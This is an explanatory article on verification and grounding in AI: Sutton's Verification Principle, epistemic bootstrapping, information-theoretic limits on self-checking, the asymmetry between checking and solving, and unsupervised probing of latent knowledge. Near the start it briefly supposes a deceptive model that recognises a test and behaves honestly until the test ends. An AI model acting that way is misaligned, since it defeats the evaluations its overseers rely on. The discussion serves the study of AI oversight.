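# Grounding and verification in AI: which knowledge needs evidence from outside the system

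## What verification needs, and where an answer can come from

Verification in artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out whether an answer is correct. Developers need it when they train a model, because training has to reward some outputs over others, and users need it because a fluent answer may still be wrong. AI systems now do part of this work themselves by rereading their answers, running the programs they have written and looking things up. How far that can go depends largely on the kind of claim, and researchers disagree about the limits and about which claims need evidence that the system did not produce.

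Suppose that a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write more text, makes these five claims:

1. 4,127 × 386 = 1,593,022.
2. The function it has just written sorts any list of numbers.
3. A new compound melts at 142 °C.
4. Its summary of a medical leaflet will help one particular patient understand her treatment.
5. The next model that its developer trains will not deceive its users.

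A calculator can settle whether a model's multiplication is correct because its result follows from the rules of arithmetic, regardless of the model's answer or stated confidence. The model may have produced the right product from a learned pattern without working it out.

Verifying the sorting function takes more work. Running it on a thousand lists shows only whether it sorts those lists correctly. One failure refutes the claim that it sorts every list, but no number of successes establishes it, because there are infinitely many lists. A proof can cover them all, and a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic, can confirm the proof. But someone must first specify what "sort" means. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list will pass. The specification must also require that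 the output contain the same numbers as the input, and the proof checker cannot detect if this requirement is missing.

A chemist measures a compound's melting point by heating a sample and reading a thermometer. An AI model can estimate it from similar compounds, and a simulation can calculate it. Either may come close, but both carry errors from the data or equations behind them. The measurement can also be wrong, for example because impurities usually lower a melting point, but that error doesn't come from the model.

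The evidence about the summary comes from testing whether the patient can explain what her treatment involves after reading it. A doctor who reads the summary and finds it clear is only predicting the result of that test. Silver and Sutton (2025) make the same distinction in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Both work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. They contrast "human prejudgement", where an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences, with "grounded rewards", which measure the consequences. A person's report that a cake was tasty or that a headache still hurts counts as grounded, so they don't object to human feedback in general.

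Nothing available today settles the claim about the next model. There is no agreed formal definition of deception that a computer could check, and nobody can observe the model before it exists. Developers can test present models and argue that the next one will resemble them, but the tests do not establish that resemblance. Even after training, observation will be harder than with the thermometer, because a deceptive model that recognised a test could behave honestly until the test ended.

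### Three sources of an answer

In these examples, an answer can come from three places. *Own judgement* is a check that uses only what the model already believes, as when it rereads or grades its work. An *exact check* is a computation whose result does not depend on the model's beliefs, such as applying the rules of a game, running a program, or using a proof checker. *Observation* takes in new information from the world, including people.

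A model can catch some of its own errors without new information. When it rereads the multiplication, it can check that the product ends in 2, because 7 × 6 = 42. This works because the product follows from arithmetic the model has already learned, whereas the melting point does not follow from anything it has reliably learned.

The division between exact checks and observation matters just as much, and it is easy to overlook because both give the model a result it cannot override. In *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025), the podcast host Patel asked Sutton why training that had worked on olympiad mathematics could not extend to other fields. Sutton replied that mathematics is "more computational", a matter of carrying out the consequences of assumptions, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned." Even a very good proof checker therefore cannot establish a substance's melting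 point.

Simulators fall between the two. Silver and Sutton include the tensile strength that a materials simulator reports for a new material among their examples of grounded rewards. This figure doesn't depend on the AI model's own assessment, and in that respect it is an exact check. But it establishes only what follows from the simulator's equations, and a physical test is still needed to find out whether the material itself is that strong.

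### Ground truth, proxies and closed loops

*Ground truth* is the correct answer to a question, or the best available record of it, obtained independently of the system under test. Independence matters because a model's answer cannot count as evidence for itself. What serves as ground truth depends on the question. In the same interview Sutton said that large language models have no ground truth, because nothing in their set-up defines the right thing to say. Patel objected that such a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and adjusts when the prediction fails. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world responds. Patel has a point, because the training text is ground truth for what the writer wrote next, though not for whether the writer was right.

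Verification can take very little effort when the ground truth is already known. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on the difference in effort between solving and checking, gives the example of a competition mathematics problem, where anyone with the answer key can check a final answer at once. Its opposite example is a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a general population. Checking against the answer key is quick because someone did the work beforehand, and no one has done that work for the diet.

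When ground truth is slow or expensive to get, people use a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for what they care about. A patient's star rating is a proxy for her understanding of the treatment, and so is the doctor's opinion of the summary. Often only proxies are available, but a proxy may stop matching what it is meant to measure.

A *closed loop* is training or revision in which all the feedback comes from the model's own judgement. A model that writes essays, grades them and learns from the grades is in a closed loop, but a model that writes programs and learns from whether they run is not, because running the programs provides outside feedback. Engineers use the phrase in nearly the opposite sense, for a controller that corrects itself by reading a sensor, as a thermostat does.

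In verification, *grounding* means tying a belief to evidence from its subject matter, as the thermometer reading does for the melting point. This differs from the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that problem as the question of how a system's symbols can mean anything independently of the people who interpret them.

### Sutton's Verification Principle

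Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, treated verification as the central problem of AI in a series of short essays in November 2001. In *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, Sutton (2001) observed that any system with a lot of knowledge will have some of it wrong, and asked whether people or the machine should correct the errors. In practice, people corrected them. He thought this limited the field, because a system that relies on manual tuning cannot grow beyond what a few programmers can hold in their heads. Three days later, in *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) stated the Verification Principle, which holds that an AI system can build up knowledge and keep it correct only to the extent that it can "verify that knowledge itself."

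His main example of success is Deep Blue, the chess machine that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *Deep Blue* (2001), Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built the machine, credit its success to massively parallel search and a complex evaluation function, among other things. A search program tries a move, then the opponent's replies, then its own replies to those, and so on to some depth, where the evaluation function scores each resulting position. The program picks the move that leads to the best score the opponent cannot prevent. Nobody has to tell it which moves are good. Many early chess programs instead relied on rules that programmers wrote for each kind of position, but the rules interacted in unexpected ways, and search programs outperformed them.

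However, Deep Blue only partly verified its moves, because it could not search to the end of the game. Its choice depended on a scoring function that people had tuned and that the machine never assessed. Sutton contrasts Deep Blue with TD-Gammon, the backgammon program that Tesauro (1995) described in *Temporal difference learning and TD-Gammon*. TD-Gammon is a neural network that learns to score positions from the outcomes of games it plays against itself. The rules of backgammon determine when a game is over and who has won, so every game provides a result that can be used to correct the scores.

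Sutton also points to the level of what happens after an action, which neither program had to check. In chess, a programmer can enter the result of every legal move. Outside games, this approach quickly fails because results are less certain. If Sutton takes a bagel to Leslie's office, for example, she may not be there.

His examples of failure are the large hand-built knowledge bases of the time, especially CYC, in which people entered facts such as "Birds have wings". That entry is nearly always true, but the system had no way to find that out, and people had to catch every error. A companion note, Sutton (2001), showed why builders skipped the verifier. Writing down that the lunchroom is one floor below is easy, but to verify it, a robot needs routines for finding the stairs, coping with a closed door and recognising the lunchroom, and a separate test of whether it has arrived. The note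 calls knowledge "grounded" once it connects to sensation and action, even if nothing tests it, which is a weaker standard than evidence requires. A visual chair detector is grounded in this sense, yet people must still say which objects are chairs. A robot that has a routine for trying to sit, and a way to measure whether it succeeded, can correct its own idea of a "sittable thing".

Sutton suggested the general form of this proposal about twenty months earlier, in a March 2000 essay. He suggested that much of what we know consists of conditional predictions, each of which specifies a starting state, a way of behaving, and an event that determines when to compare the prediction with the outcome. One example is "Go to the corner and a bus will come within an hour." You can test this by going to the corner and waiting until the bus arrives or the hour is up, without needing a person to interpret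 the result.

Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, found a difficulty even here. They took recordings of a robotic arm under human control and compared two learned predictions of the angle of its elbow motor. Both had the same target, a sum of future angles in which later ones count for less:

G = C₁ + 0.99 C₂ + 0.99² C₃ + …

where C₁ is the angle at the next time step, C₂ the one after, and so on. The weighting makes the prediction look roughly 2.5 seconds ahead. One of the two rose before the angle rose and dropped before it dropped. The other simply tracked the current angle and anticipated nothing, yet it had the smaller error from moment to moment and over the whole trial. Anyone who selected by error alone would keep the prediction that does not predict. This is a single illustration from one dataset, but it is enough to show that a score can be a poor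 proxy when every number in it comes from real measurements. Kearney and Pilarski add that nothing in the world dictates which situations to average the error over. Someone has to choose.

### Discovery as variation, evaluation and retention

Sutton has held to the principle. His slogans for AI research, which he revised in 2006 and posted again in April 2025, include "Don't ask the agent to know what it can't verify", according to *Explaining Richard Sutton's AI Research Slogans*. In 2026 he extended the idea from keeping knowledge to finding it, in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded talk about AI in science and mathematics. He defines discovery as three steps: variation (try many things), evaluation (see which work) and selective retention (keep those). He credits the scheme to the psychologist Donald Campbell and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, among others, and finds it in natural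 selection, the scientific method and reinforcement learning. The variation need not be completely blind, since a good scientist does not pick theories at random. But there must be some uncertainty about where the answer lies, or finding it would not be a discovery.

Sutton adds a diagnosis of generative AI, meaning systems that learn to produce text or images resembling their examples. These systems have variation, because chance enters into each output, but training on examples alone gives them no way to evaluate what they produce, and so nothing to retain. Sutton overstates this when he says that their output is never both novel and good, since a chance departure from the source material may happen to be good. He allows for this later in the talk, when he says that novelty "flickers away" if nobody recognises its value. That claim is more defensible, and it emphasises the need for evaluation.

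Sutton's claim also does not apply to all language models. He grants that developers have taken some of them beyond learning from examples, and he lists Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on a language model, among the systems capable of true discovery, along with the Go program AlphaGo and the theorem prover AlphaProof. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* points out that such systems succeed on tasks with a clear test, such as whether a program runs or a proof step is valid, and calls it an open question how far the approach extends beyond them.

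### Who runs the check, and where the answer comes from

In the talk Sutton allows evaluation to come from a person, as when a user picks the best of several generated pictures, or from an explicit goal that the system has. Only with such a goal, he says, will AI become fully autonomous. It would be easy to hear in this, and in the words "verify that knowledge itself", a claim that a sufficiently capable system needs nothing from outside. His examples do not support that reading. They are about who carries out the check, which is a separate matter from what the result depends on:

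| Check | Who runs it | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon corrects its scoring of positions | The program | Exact check: the rules fix who won |
| Deep Blue compares two moves | The program | Exact check for the moves; people's tuning for the final score |
| A robot tests whether an object is a chair | The robot | Observation: the seat holds or it does not |
| A user picks the best of several pictures | A person | Observation of that person's taste |
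| A model grades its own essay | The model | Own judgement |

None of Sutton's successful systems settles a question by consulting its own beliefs. The robot runs the sitting test without help, but it cannot decide the result. He says much the same in the talk: "the evaluation comes from the domain and what you're trying to do." His recent work fits this. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, which presents the company, reports that the two call synthetic data "a big mistake".

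A check can provide evidence without involving a person. When an automated laboratory heats a compound and logs the temperature, the result is still an observation, even though no chemist took part. Involving a person doesn't guarantee evidence either, since an editor who approves a model's claim because it sounded confident adds no evidence for it.

A goal does not supply the answer, and neither does a person's presence. One of Silver and Sutton's examples is a system given the goal of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The goal defines success, but the system can learn whether it has succeeded only from measurements of the air. For the claim about the next model, the developer could write down the goal today and have a machine do the entire check, but the machine would have no model to observe until someone had trained it.

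## The case that beliefs about the world need outside evidence

In Sutton's examples of success, the answer always comes from somewhere other than the system's beliefs. Whether it has to is an old question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Philosophers have mostly asked whether a source of beliefs can establish its own reliability. According to a separate argument from physics and information theory, there is a limit to how much a system can know about something that has never affected it, even indirectly. The philosophers' argument also applies to mathematics, while the information-theoretic one applies only to facts about the world, such as melting points.

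### A gauge that certifies itself

Jonathan Vogel's *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000) describes a driver called Roxanne, whose car has an accurate fuel gauge. She believes its readings without knowing whether it is accurate. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* sets out her procedure, she sees that the gauge reads full, concludes that the tank is full, and combines these into the belief that on this occasion the gauge read full and the tank was full. She repeats this on other days with other readings until she has a long record without an error, then infers that the gauge is reliable. Each step looks respectable, because her eyesight is good, the gauge is accurate, and people often learn by generalising from past cases. Yet she has learned nothing about the gauge from this procedure, which Vogel calls bootstrapping.

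Suppose instead that the gauge always read ten litres too high. Roxanne would compile the same perfect record, because she takes her figure for the tank from the gauge. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* discusses the case under the label "no-lose epistemology", because her test could not have shown the gauge to be wrong. The perfect record is certain whether the gauge is good or bad, so it cannot favour either possibility. Filling the tank at a fuel pump would test the gauge. If the gauge on a 60-litre tank reads a quarter full, filling the tank should take 45 litres, and if it takes 55, the gauge is reading ten litres too high. The pump's meter may be faulty too, but it is unlikely to be wrong in the way that would hide the gauge's error.

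Roxanne could still catch some faults from the driver's seat. If the fuel gauge jumped from a quarter to full without a refill, she would know something was wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alvin Goldman makes this point about eyesight. If someone's vision failed at random, they would form many inconsistent beliefs and stop trusting their eyes. A constant bias produces no such inconsistency. Similarly, a language model that grades its own answers may detect when two of them conflict, but it will miss an error that affects both the answer and the grade.

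Ludwig Wittgenstein gives a shorter example in section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone who is unsure when a train leaves tries to check by picturing the timetable. Wittgenstein objects that the image can't confirm the memory unless the image can itself be tested, and compares the check to buying "several copies of the morning paper" to make sure that what it says is true. A second copy would reveal a smudge or a misprint in the first, but not a reporter's mistake, because both copies come from the same report. Wittgenstein's subject was narrower than evidence in general. In the surrounding sections, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains, he argues that nobody could establish meanings for the signs of a language that only its user could in principle understand. But his principle that justification consists in "appealing to something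 independent" applies equally to the fuel gauge.

### Why the circle is hard to avoid

William Alston named the general problem in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). An argument is epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source with premises that come from that source. Roxanne's argument isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense, because "the gauge is reliable" is not one of her premises, but she needs that claim to be entitled to the premises she does use.

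Alston thought that nobody can show the most basic sources of belief to be reliable without relying on those same sources. To show that sense perception is reliable, one would collect a sample of perceptual beliefs and count how many are true, but finding out which are true takes more perception. The same problem applies to memory and reasoning. He also held that a circular argument can still justify its conclusion if the source really is reliable. But this doesn't help anyone choose between sources. As he pointed out, it is equally true of crystal-ball gazing that, if it is reliable, its track record will show that it is.

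Stewart Cohen turned this into a dilemma in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002). His "KR principle" holds that a source can give a person knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. If we reject the principle, knowledge of reliability becomes too easy. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* discusses one of Cohen's cases, in which a father is about to buy his son a red table. The boy asks whether it might be a white table under red lights. The father answers that it looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red lights. Cohen finds it very implausible that anyone could rule out trick lighting this way. But if we keep the principle and require knowledge of reliability to come first, we can never begin, because we would need to know the source is reliable before trusting any of its results, and we would need some trusted results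 to know that it is reliable.

The dilemma threatens the case for outside evidence as well as the case against it. If we can't show that any source is reliable without circular reasoning, a thermometer seems no more trustworthy than a model's own opinion. But Alston's problem concerns basic sources, which can't be checked against anything more basic. People can check a fuel gauge against a pump, and a model's guess at a melting point against a thermometer, even though they can't test all their sources at once.

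### Trust without proof

Reliabilists respond to the dilemma by rejecting Cohen's principle. They hold that a belief is justified if a sufficiently reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows that the process is reliable. Goldman set out the view in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), a paper that broke with established thinking about justification, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*. On this view Roxanne's belief that her tank is full is justified. This seems right, since people rely on their eyes to cross a road without first testing them.

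Vogel objects that reliabilism must then approve of the bootstrapping too, since every step in it is reliable. Becker (2013), in *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge*, replies that the problem comes from too crude a notion of "reliable". Some reliabilists also require a person to test a method against their other methods, which again calls for evidence from the pump. Peter Markie, in *Easy knowledge* (2005), accepts that a person can know something from a source before checking that source. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he faults bootstrapping because a circular argument cannot persuade someone who already doubts the source. That seems too weak for Roxanne's case, because nobody in the story doubts the gauge. She does not know whether it works, and her procedure leaves her no better informed. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and *Easy Knowledge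 Revisited* (2025) still treats it as a puzzle why a legitimate method should not be able to certify itself.

None of these replies makes outside evidence unnecessary. Reliability is a relation between a source and its subject matter, and the gauge is reliable because a float in the tank moves the needle. Without that connection, reliabilists would no longer count Roxanne's belief as justified. They require the connection to exist, even though they don't require her to prove it. An AI system may likewise trust a sensor's readings without proof, as long as something in the world is moving the sensor.

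Coherentists seem to pose a more serious threat. They hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs, so a large and tightly connected system supports all its members at once. If so, a model might be able to justify its beliefs by making them consistent. But James Van Cleve objects, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that coherentism still allows Roxanne's reasoning. The only difference is that she gains knowledge of the tank and the gauge at the same time.

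An older objection to coherentism is that a good novel is also coherent. Laurence BonJour, one of coherentism's best-known defenders, accepted that this objection had force in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). His Observation Requirement says that a system of beliefs about the world must include beliefs that arise involuntarily, such as the belief that there is a red book on the desk when someone looks up and sees it, and must treat many of these as likely to be true. He thought a system that didn't meet this requirement would not even be a candidate for knowledge of the world. So his coherentism still needs observations, although coherence determines what to make of them. He later gave up coherentism.

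### Why knowledge takes contact

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, gave a physical version of the argument in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* (2008). In his frequent metaphor, an accurate map requires contact with the territory. The essay supports this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary gatekeeper at a door between two halves of a box of gas. By letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, the demon would heat one side and cool the other without doing any work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

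According to the essay, what the demon can do depends on what it knows about the gas. Suppose the gas has four possible states and the demon's record has four possible values. If the record always matches the gas, the pair (record, gas) has four possible states: (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4). The demon can use its record to drive the gas into state 1 from wherever it started, which leaves (1,1), (2,1), (3,1) and (4,1). Physics allows this because there are still four states. If the record has nothing to do with the gas, the pair has sixteen possible states, and driving the gas into state 1 while keeping the record would reduce them to four. Liouville's theorem, a result about how physical systems develop over time, rules this out. The record can come to match the gas only if the gas affects it, because a demon whose beliefs were always right without evidence would be a perpetual motion machine.

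Yudkowsky adds that acquiring the match takes energy. Others say the energy goes into erasing the old record to make room for a new one, but the point about evidence holds either way. The contact can also be indirect. Nobody watched the early universe, but its radiation reached telescopes, astronomers recorded their measurements, and other people read them. A language model has evidence about the world through many chains like this, because its training text records an enormous number of human observations.

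### One thermometer, read a hundred times

The argument can be put in numbers. Suppose a laboratory freezer has either stayed cold or thawed overnight, with even odds, and a cheap thermometer gives the right answer 80% of the time in either case. It reads "thawed". The probability that the freezer has thawed is now

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The technician who took the reading then recalls it a hundred times. The probability stays at 80%, because she would have the same memory whether the reading was right or wrong. If she mistook the hundred recollections for a hundred readings, she would multiply the odds by four each time, ending at 4¹⁰⁰ to 1. She would be almost certain, but people who reasoned this way would still be wrong one time in five.

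A second thermometer, with errors unrelated to those of the first, also reads "thawed". If the freezer has thawed, both readings are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it hasn't, both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The probability that it has thawed therefore rises to 0.64/0.68, or about 94%. This calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated. If there were an even chance that the second thermometer merely repeated the first one's result, agreement would raise the probability only to about 86%. Agreement among several judge models is hard to interpret for the same reason.

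The data processing inequality generalizes this. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another on average. Before any reading, the freezer's state has one bit of uncertainty, the same as a fair coin toss. One reading reduces this to about 0.72 bits, so it carries about 0.28 bits of information. Two independent readings together carry about 0.46 bits.

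Now let W be the state of the world, D the data and M the model, and suppose that W affects M only through D. Then

I(W;M) ≤ I(W;D).

The proof is short. One can split the information that D and M jointly carry about W in two ways:

I(W;D) + I(W;M | D) = I(W;M) + I(W;D | M).

The bar means "once we know". Once we know D, the model adds no information about W, because everything it got from the world came through D. So the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, and the inequality follows. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the inequality covers random as well as deterministic processing, so a model can't avoid the limit by sampling many answers.

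The same reasoning applies to a closed loop. If a new model M′ learns only from text that a model M produced, then I(W;M′) ≤ I(W;M). The new model can have less information about the world than M, but not more. If the developers use the original data D again, the limit goes back up to I(W;D).

D includes the training text, users' corrections, search results and whatever the engineers built in from their own experience, such as the scoring function that people tuned for Deep Blue. The limit can therefore be very high, and a model may be far below it. The inequality also allows lucky guesses. A model with no information about a compound may still guess its melting point, but no more reliably than chance and its prior knowledge allow.

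### What thinking can add

People can learn from calculation alone, which a careless reading of the inequality would rule out. Someone who works out 4,127 × 386 learns something. But the product follows from the rules of arithmetic, so in Claude Shannon's theory, where mutual information comes from, working it out yields no information. Yudkowsky set the discovery of logical truths aside as a complication, and said that his argument was about reasoners who already know every consequence of what they know, which no person or computer does.

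In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) measure how much information a reasoner with limited computing power can use. They give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's sense, the messages carry as much information about the opponent's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but an analyst without that power can predict nothing from them.

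To capture this, Xu and colleagues fix a set V of prediction methods that the reasoner is able to use. H_V(Y) is the lowest average error that any method in V achieves when it predicts Y without help, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest when it can also see X. (The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the method gave to what actually happened.) Usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

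If V contains every possible method, usable information is the same as Shannon's mutual information. The analyst's V contains only methods for reading ordinary language, so the usable information in the encrypted messages is about zero. Decrypting them is a computation, and it makes the usable information large.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. Their own measure does violate it, but the inequality still holds for Shannon's mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, gives a better description: processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the distinction inside a model, where a fact may be encoded in a form so tangled that later parts of the system can hardly use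 it. A model can therefore get better at answering questions about the world by reasoning over information it already has.

Xu and colleagues note that if X is independent of Y, X provides no usable information about Y, whatever methods V contains. Decryption helps because the messages already contained the plans. If the intercepted text were a list of random numbers, no amount of work on it would reveal when the opponent planned to attack.

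Finzi and colleagues go further and ask how much structure a limited learner can extract from data. They were puzzled by AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself with nothing but the rules. The rules and the learning procedure take up little space, and in Shannon's terms running them adds almost nothing, yet the trained network holds megabytes of what look like insights into the game. Their answer is to split the information in a dataset X into a part that can be learned and a part that looks random. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they pick the one that minimises

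|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. The length of the program that minimizes the sum of these terms is the *epiplexity* of the data, short for epistemic complexity. The remaining bits are the data's time-bounded entropy, the part that stays unpredictable within the time limit.

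The researchers tested this on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each either on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran several such rules for 48 steps from random starting rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the result. Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern, which the models learned almost immediately. They made no progress on rule 30, because its output looks random to any learner with limited computing power. On rule 54 they kept improving throughout training, and the epiplexity was high. All three rules are tiny, nearly identical programs, and the experiment used no outside data. This is good evidence that computation alone can produce things worth learning.

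The models, however, learned only how the rules play out. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity does not guarantee usefulness for any particular task. Their paper also contains the best objection to the need for observation. If a large enough computer could in principle simulate the processes that produce natural data, synthetic data could replace all of it. But someone would have to give that computer the right laws and starting conditions. Many different laws are logically consistent, and people found out which ones hold in our world by observing it.

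### What survives for each source

The argument is most restrictive when a model relies on its own judgement. A model that rereads and revises its work can draw out consequences it had missed and catch answers that contradict each other, but it can't gain information about the world beyond what its data contain. It also can't establish that its judgement is sound by consulting that judgement. This second limit holds in mathematics too, though for Vogel's reason rather than Shannon's. For example, a model that has learned a wrong rule for carrying digits may approve every product that the rule gets wrong.

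An exact check removes that problem for questions about what follows from given rules. A calculator would expose the faulty carrying rule, though people take the calculator itself on trust, much as the reliabilists allow. Exact checks can yield any amount of usable knowledge about arithmetic, chess or a program's behaviour without violating the data processing inequality, but they provide no information about the world beyond what the rules and inputs already contain.

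Only observation can raise the limit, but the argument doesn't require a new observation for every claim. Existing measurements and tested chemical laws might determine a new compound's melting point closely enough for a good calculation to find it. How well the patient understands the summary of her medical leaflet is harder to work out, because it depends partly on facts about her that nobody has written down, and someone has to ask her about those.

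## The case that a system can check much of its own work

Researchers who expect AI systems to check much of their own work mostly argue that a model's training data may support far more knowledge than the model uses today. They say that checking an answer can take much less effort than finding it, that models hold knowledge they don't use, that a strong reasoner could learn a lot from a little data, and that computation alone settles many questions people care about.

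### Checking is often easier than producing

Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, while checking a proposed pair takes a split second. The AI researcher Jason Wei collects many such cases in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly see whether it works by trying it.

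The difference in effort between solving a problem and checking the answer often comes from preparation. An answer key makes a competition problem easy to check, and a thorough set of test cases lets people check a programming exercise without reading the code. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up checking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but a name that isn't on the list still takes research.

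From these cases Wei derives what he calls verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, and he names five conditions that make a task suitable:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Developers can check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
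- The check gives a graded score, so that it can rank solutions.

His reason is that a neural network learns through many small corrections, which a check like this can supply quickly. The melting point from the opening examples meets some of the conditions, since chemists agree on what counts as the right answer and a thermometer measures it accurately. But someone has to make the compound and heat a sample to test each guess.

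As evidence, Wei observes that most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. He also observes that a benchmark that failed any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because popular benchmarks then include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The evidence gives more support to the claim that AI tends to solve easy-to-check tasks than to a proportional law.

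The alignment researcher Jan Leike applies the same idea to human reviewers in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People miss subtle bugs in a large codebase, but if another model points out a suspected bug, a person can check whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it.

### Verification is not easier in general

Wei acknowledges that checking an answer is sometimes as hard as producing it, or harder. One of his examples is a diet that takes years to test. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

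John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argues that people overlook such exceptions because their intuition comes from a class of problems called NP, roughly those whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved it, that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this belief doesn't show that checking is easier than solving in general. Wentworth's counterexample lies outside NP. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever halt.

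Cook's primes can also show that an answer may be easier to produce than to check. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but there is no known quick way to confirm, from the product alone, that it has exactly two prime factors. If the person who multiplied them also provides the factors, the check is quick. How hard an answer is to check therefore depends partly on what information comes with it.

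Defenders of the asymmetry use this to reply to Wentworth. A customer doesn't have to judge every possible program, because she can refuse any she can't follow and ask for one that obviously halts or comes with a proof. This works as long as a bad program looks unclear to her, but less well if the programmer wants to mislead her and can hide a flaw in code that looks simple. Defenders answer that a rival programmer could point out the flaw, and that a successful attack proves the software insecure even if she couldn't follow the explanation.

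That answer is convincing for the claim that a program has a security hole, because one example proves it. The claim that a program has no security holes covers every possible input, so fixing each reported hole doesn't prove it. People sometimes avoid this problem by changing the task. For example, many websites make visitors post in a more limited format instead of raw HTML, the code that web pages are written in, because it is hard to be sure that a given piece of HTML is harmless.

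Even where checking is easy, the model's own judgement is often not what makes it easy. Cook's check, for example, is a multiplication.

### Knowledge a model has but does not use

A language model may give a wrong answer even when its training text contained evidence for the right one. It might repeat a common misconception because it learned to continue text the way people write it. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find knowledge in a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, instead of relying on its output.

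Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from a set of yes-or-no questions. The researchers write out each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for each version. From every "Yes" version they subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations, and they do the same for "No", so that the last word no longer separates the two groups. Then they train a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1. This number is supposed to be the probability that the statement is true, but nobody tells the probe which statements are true. Training only minimises

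[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over the questions, where p⁺ is the probe's number for the "Yes" version and p⁻ its number for the "No" version. The left-hand term penalises inconsistency, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The right-hand term penalises indecision. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas a probe that gives 0.5 for both is perfectly consistent but scores 0.25.

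The probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' direct answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. When the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% because it imitated the errors, but the accuracy of its probe did not fall. Burns and colleagues concluded that an external source of ground truth "may not actually be necessary". They did use a little ground truth, because the formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true" and they reported whichever choice gave the higher accuracy on the test, although they describe a way to avoid this in principle.

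Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the formula cannot single out truth. A probe can get the best possible score of zero by tracking any property that some questions have and others lack, such as an even number of letters. If it gives 1 and 0 for the two versions of every question with the property, and 0 and 1 for every question without it, its answers are perfectly consistent and confident.

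The problem also appeared in practice. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS and two other methods that use no labels had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but with the added words their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The other two methods sorted the reviews by the added word, and so did CCS in many runs. When the prompt instead mentioned what a character called Alice thought of each film, the probes learned Alice's opinion. The old objection to coherentism, that many different sets of beliefs can be consistent, applies here too.

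### Searching for labels that fit together

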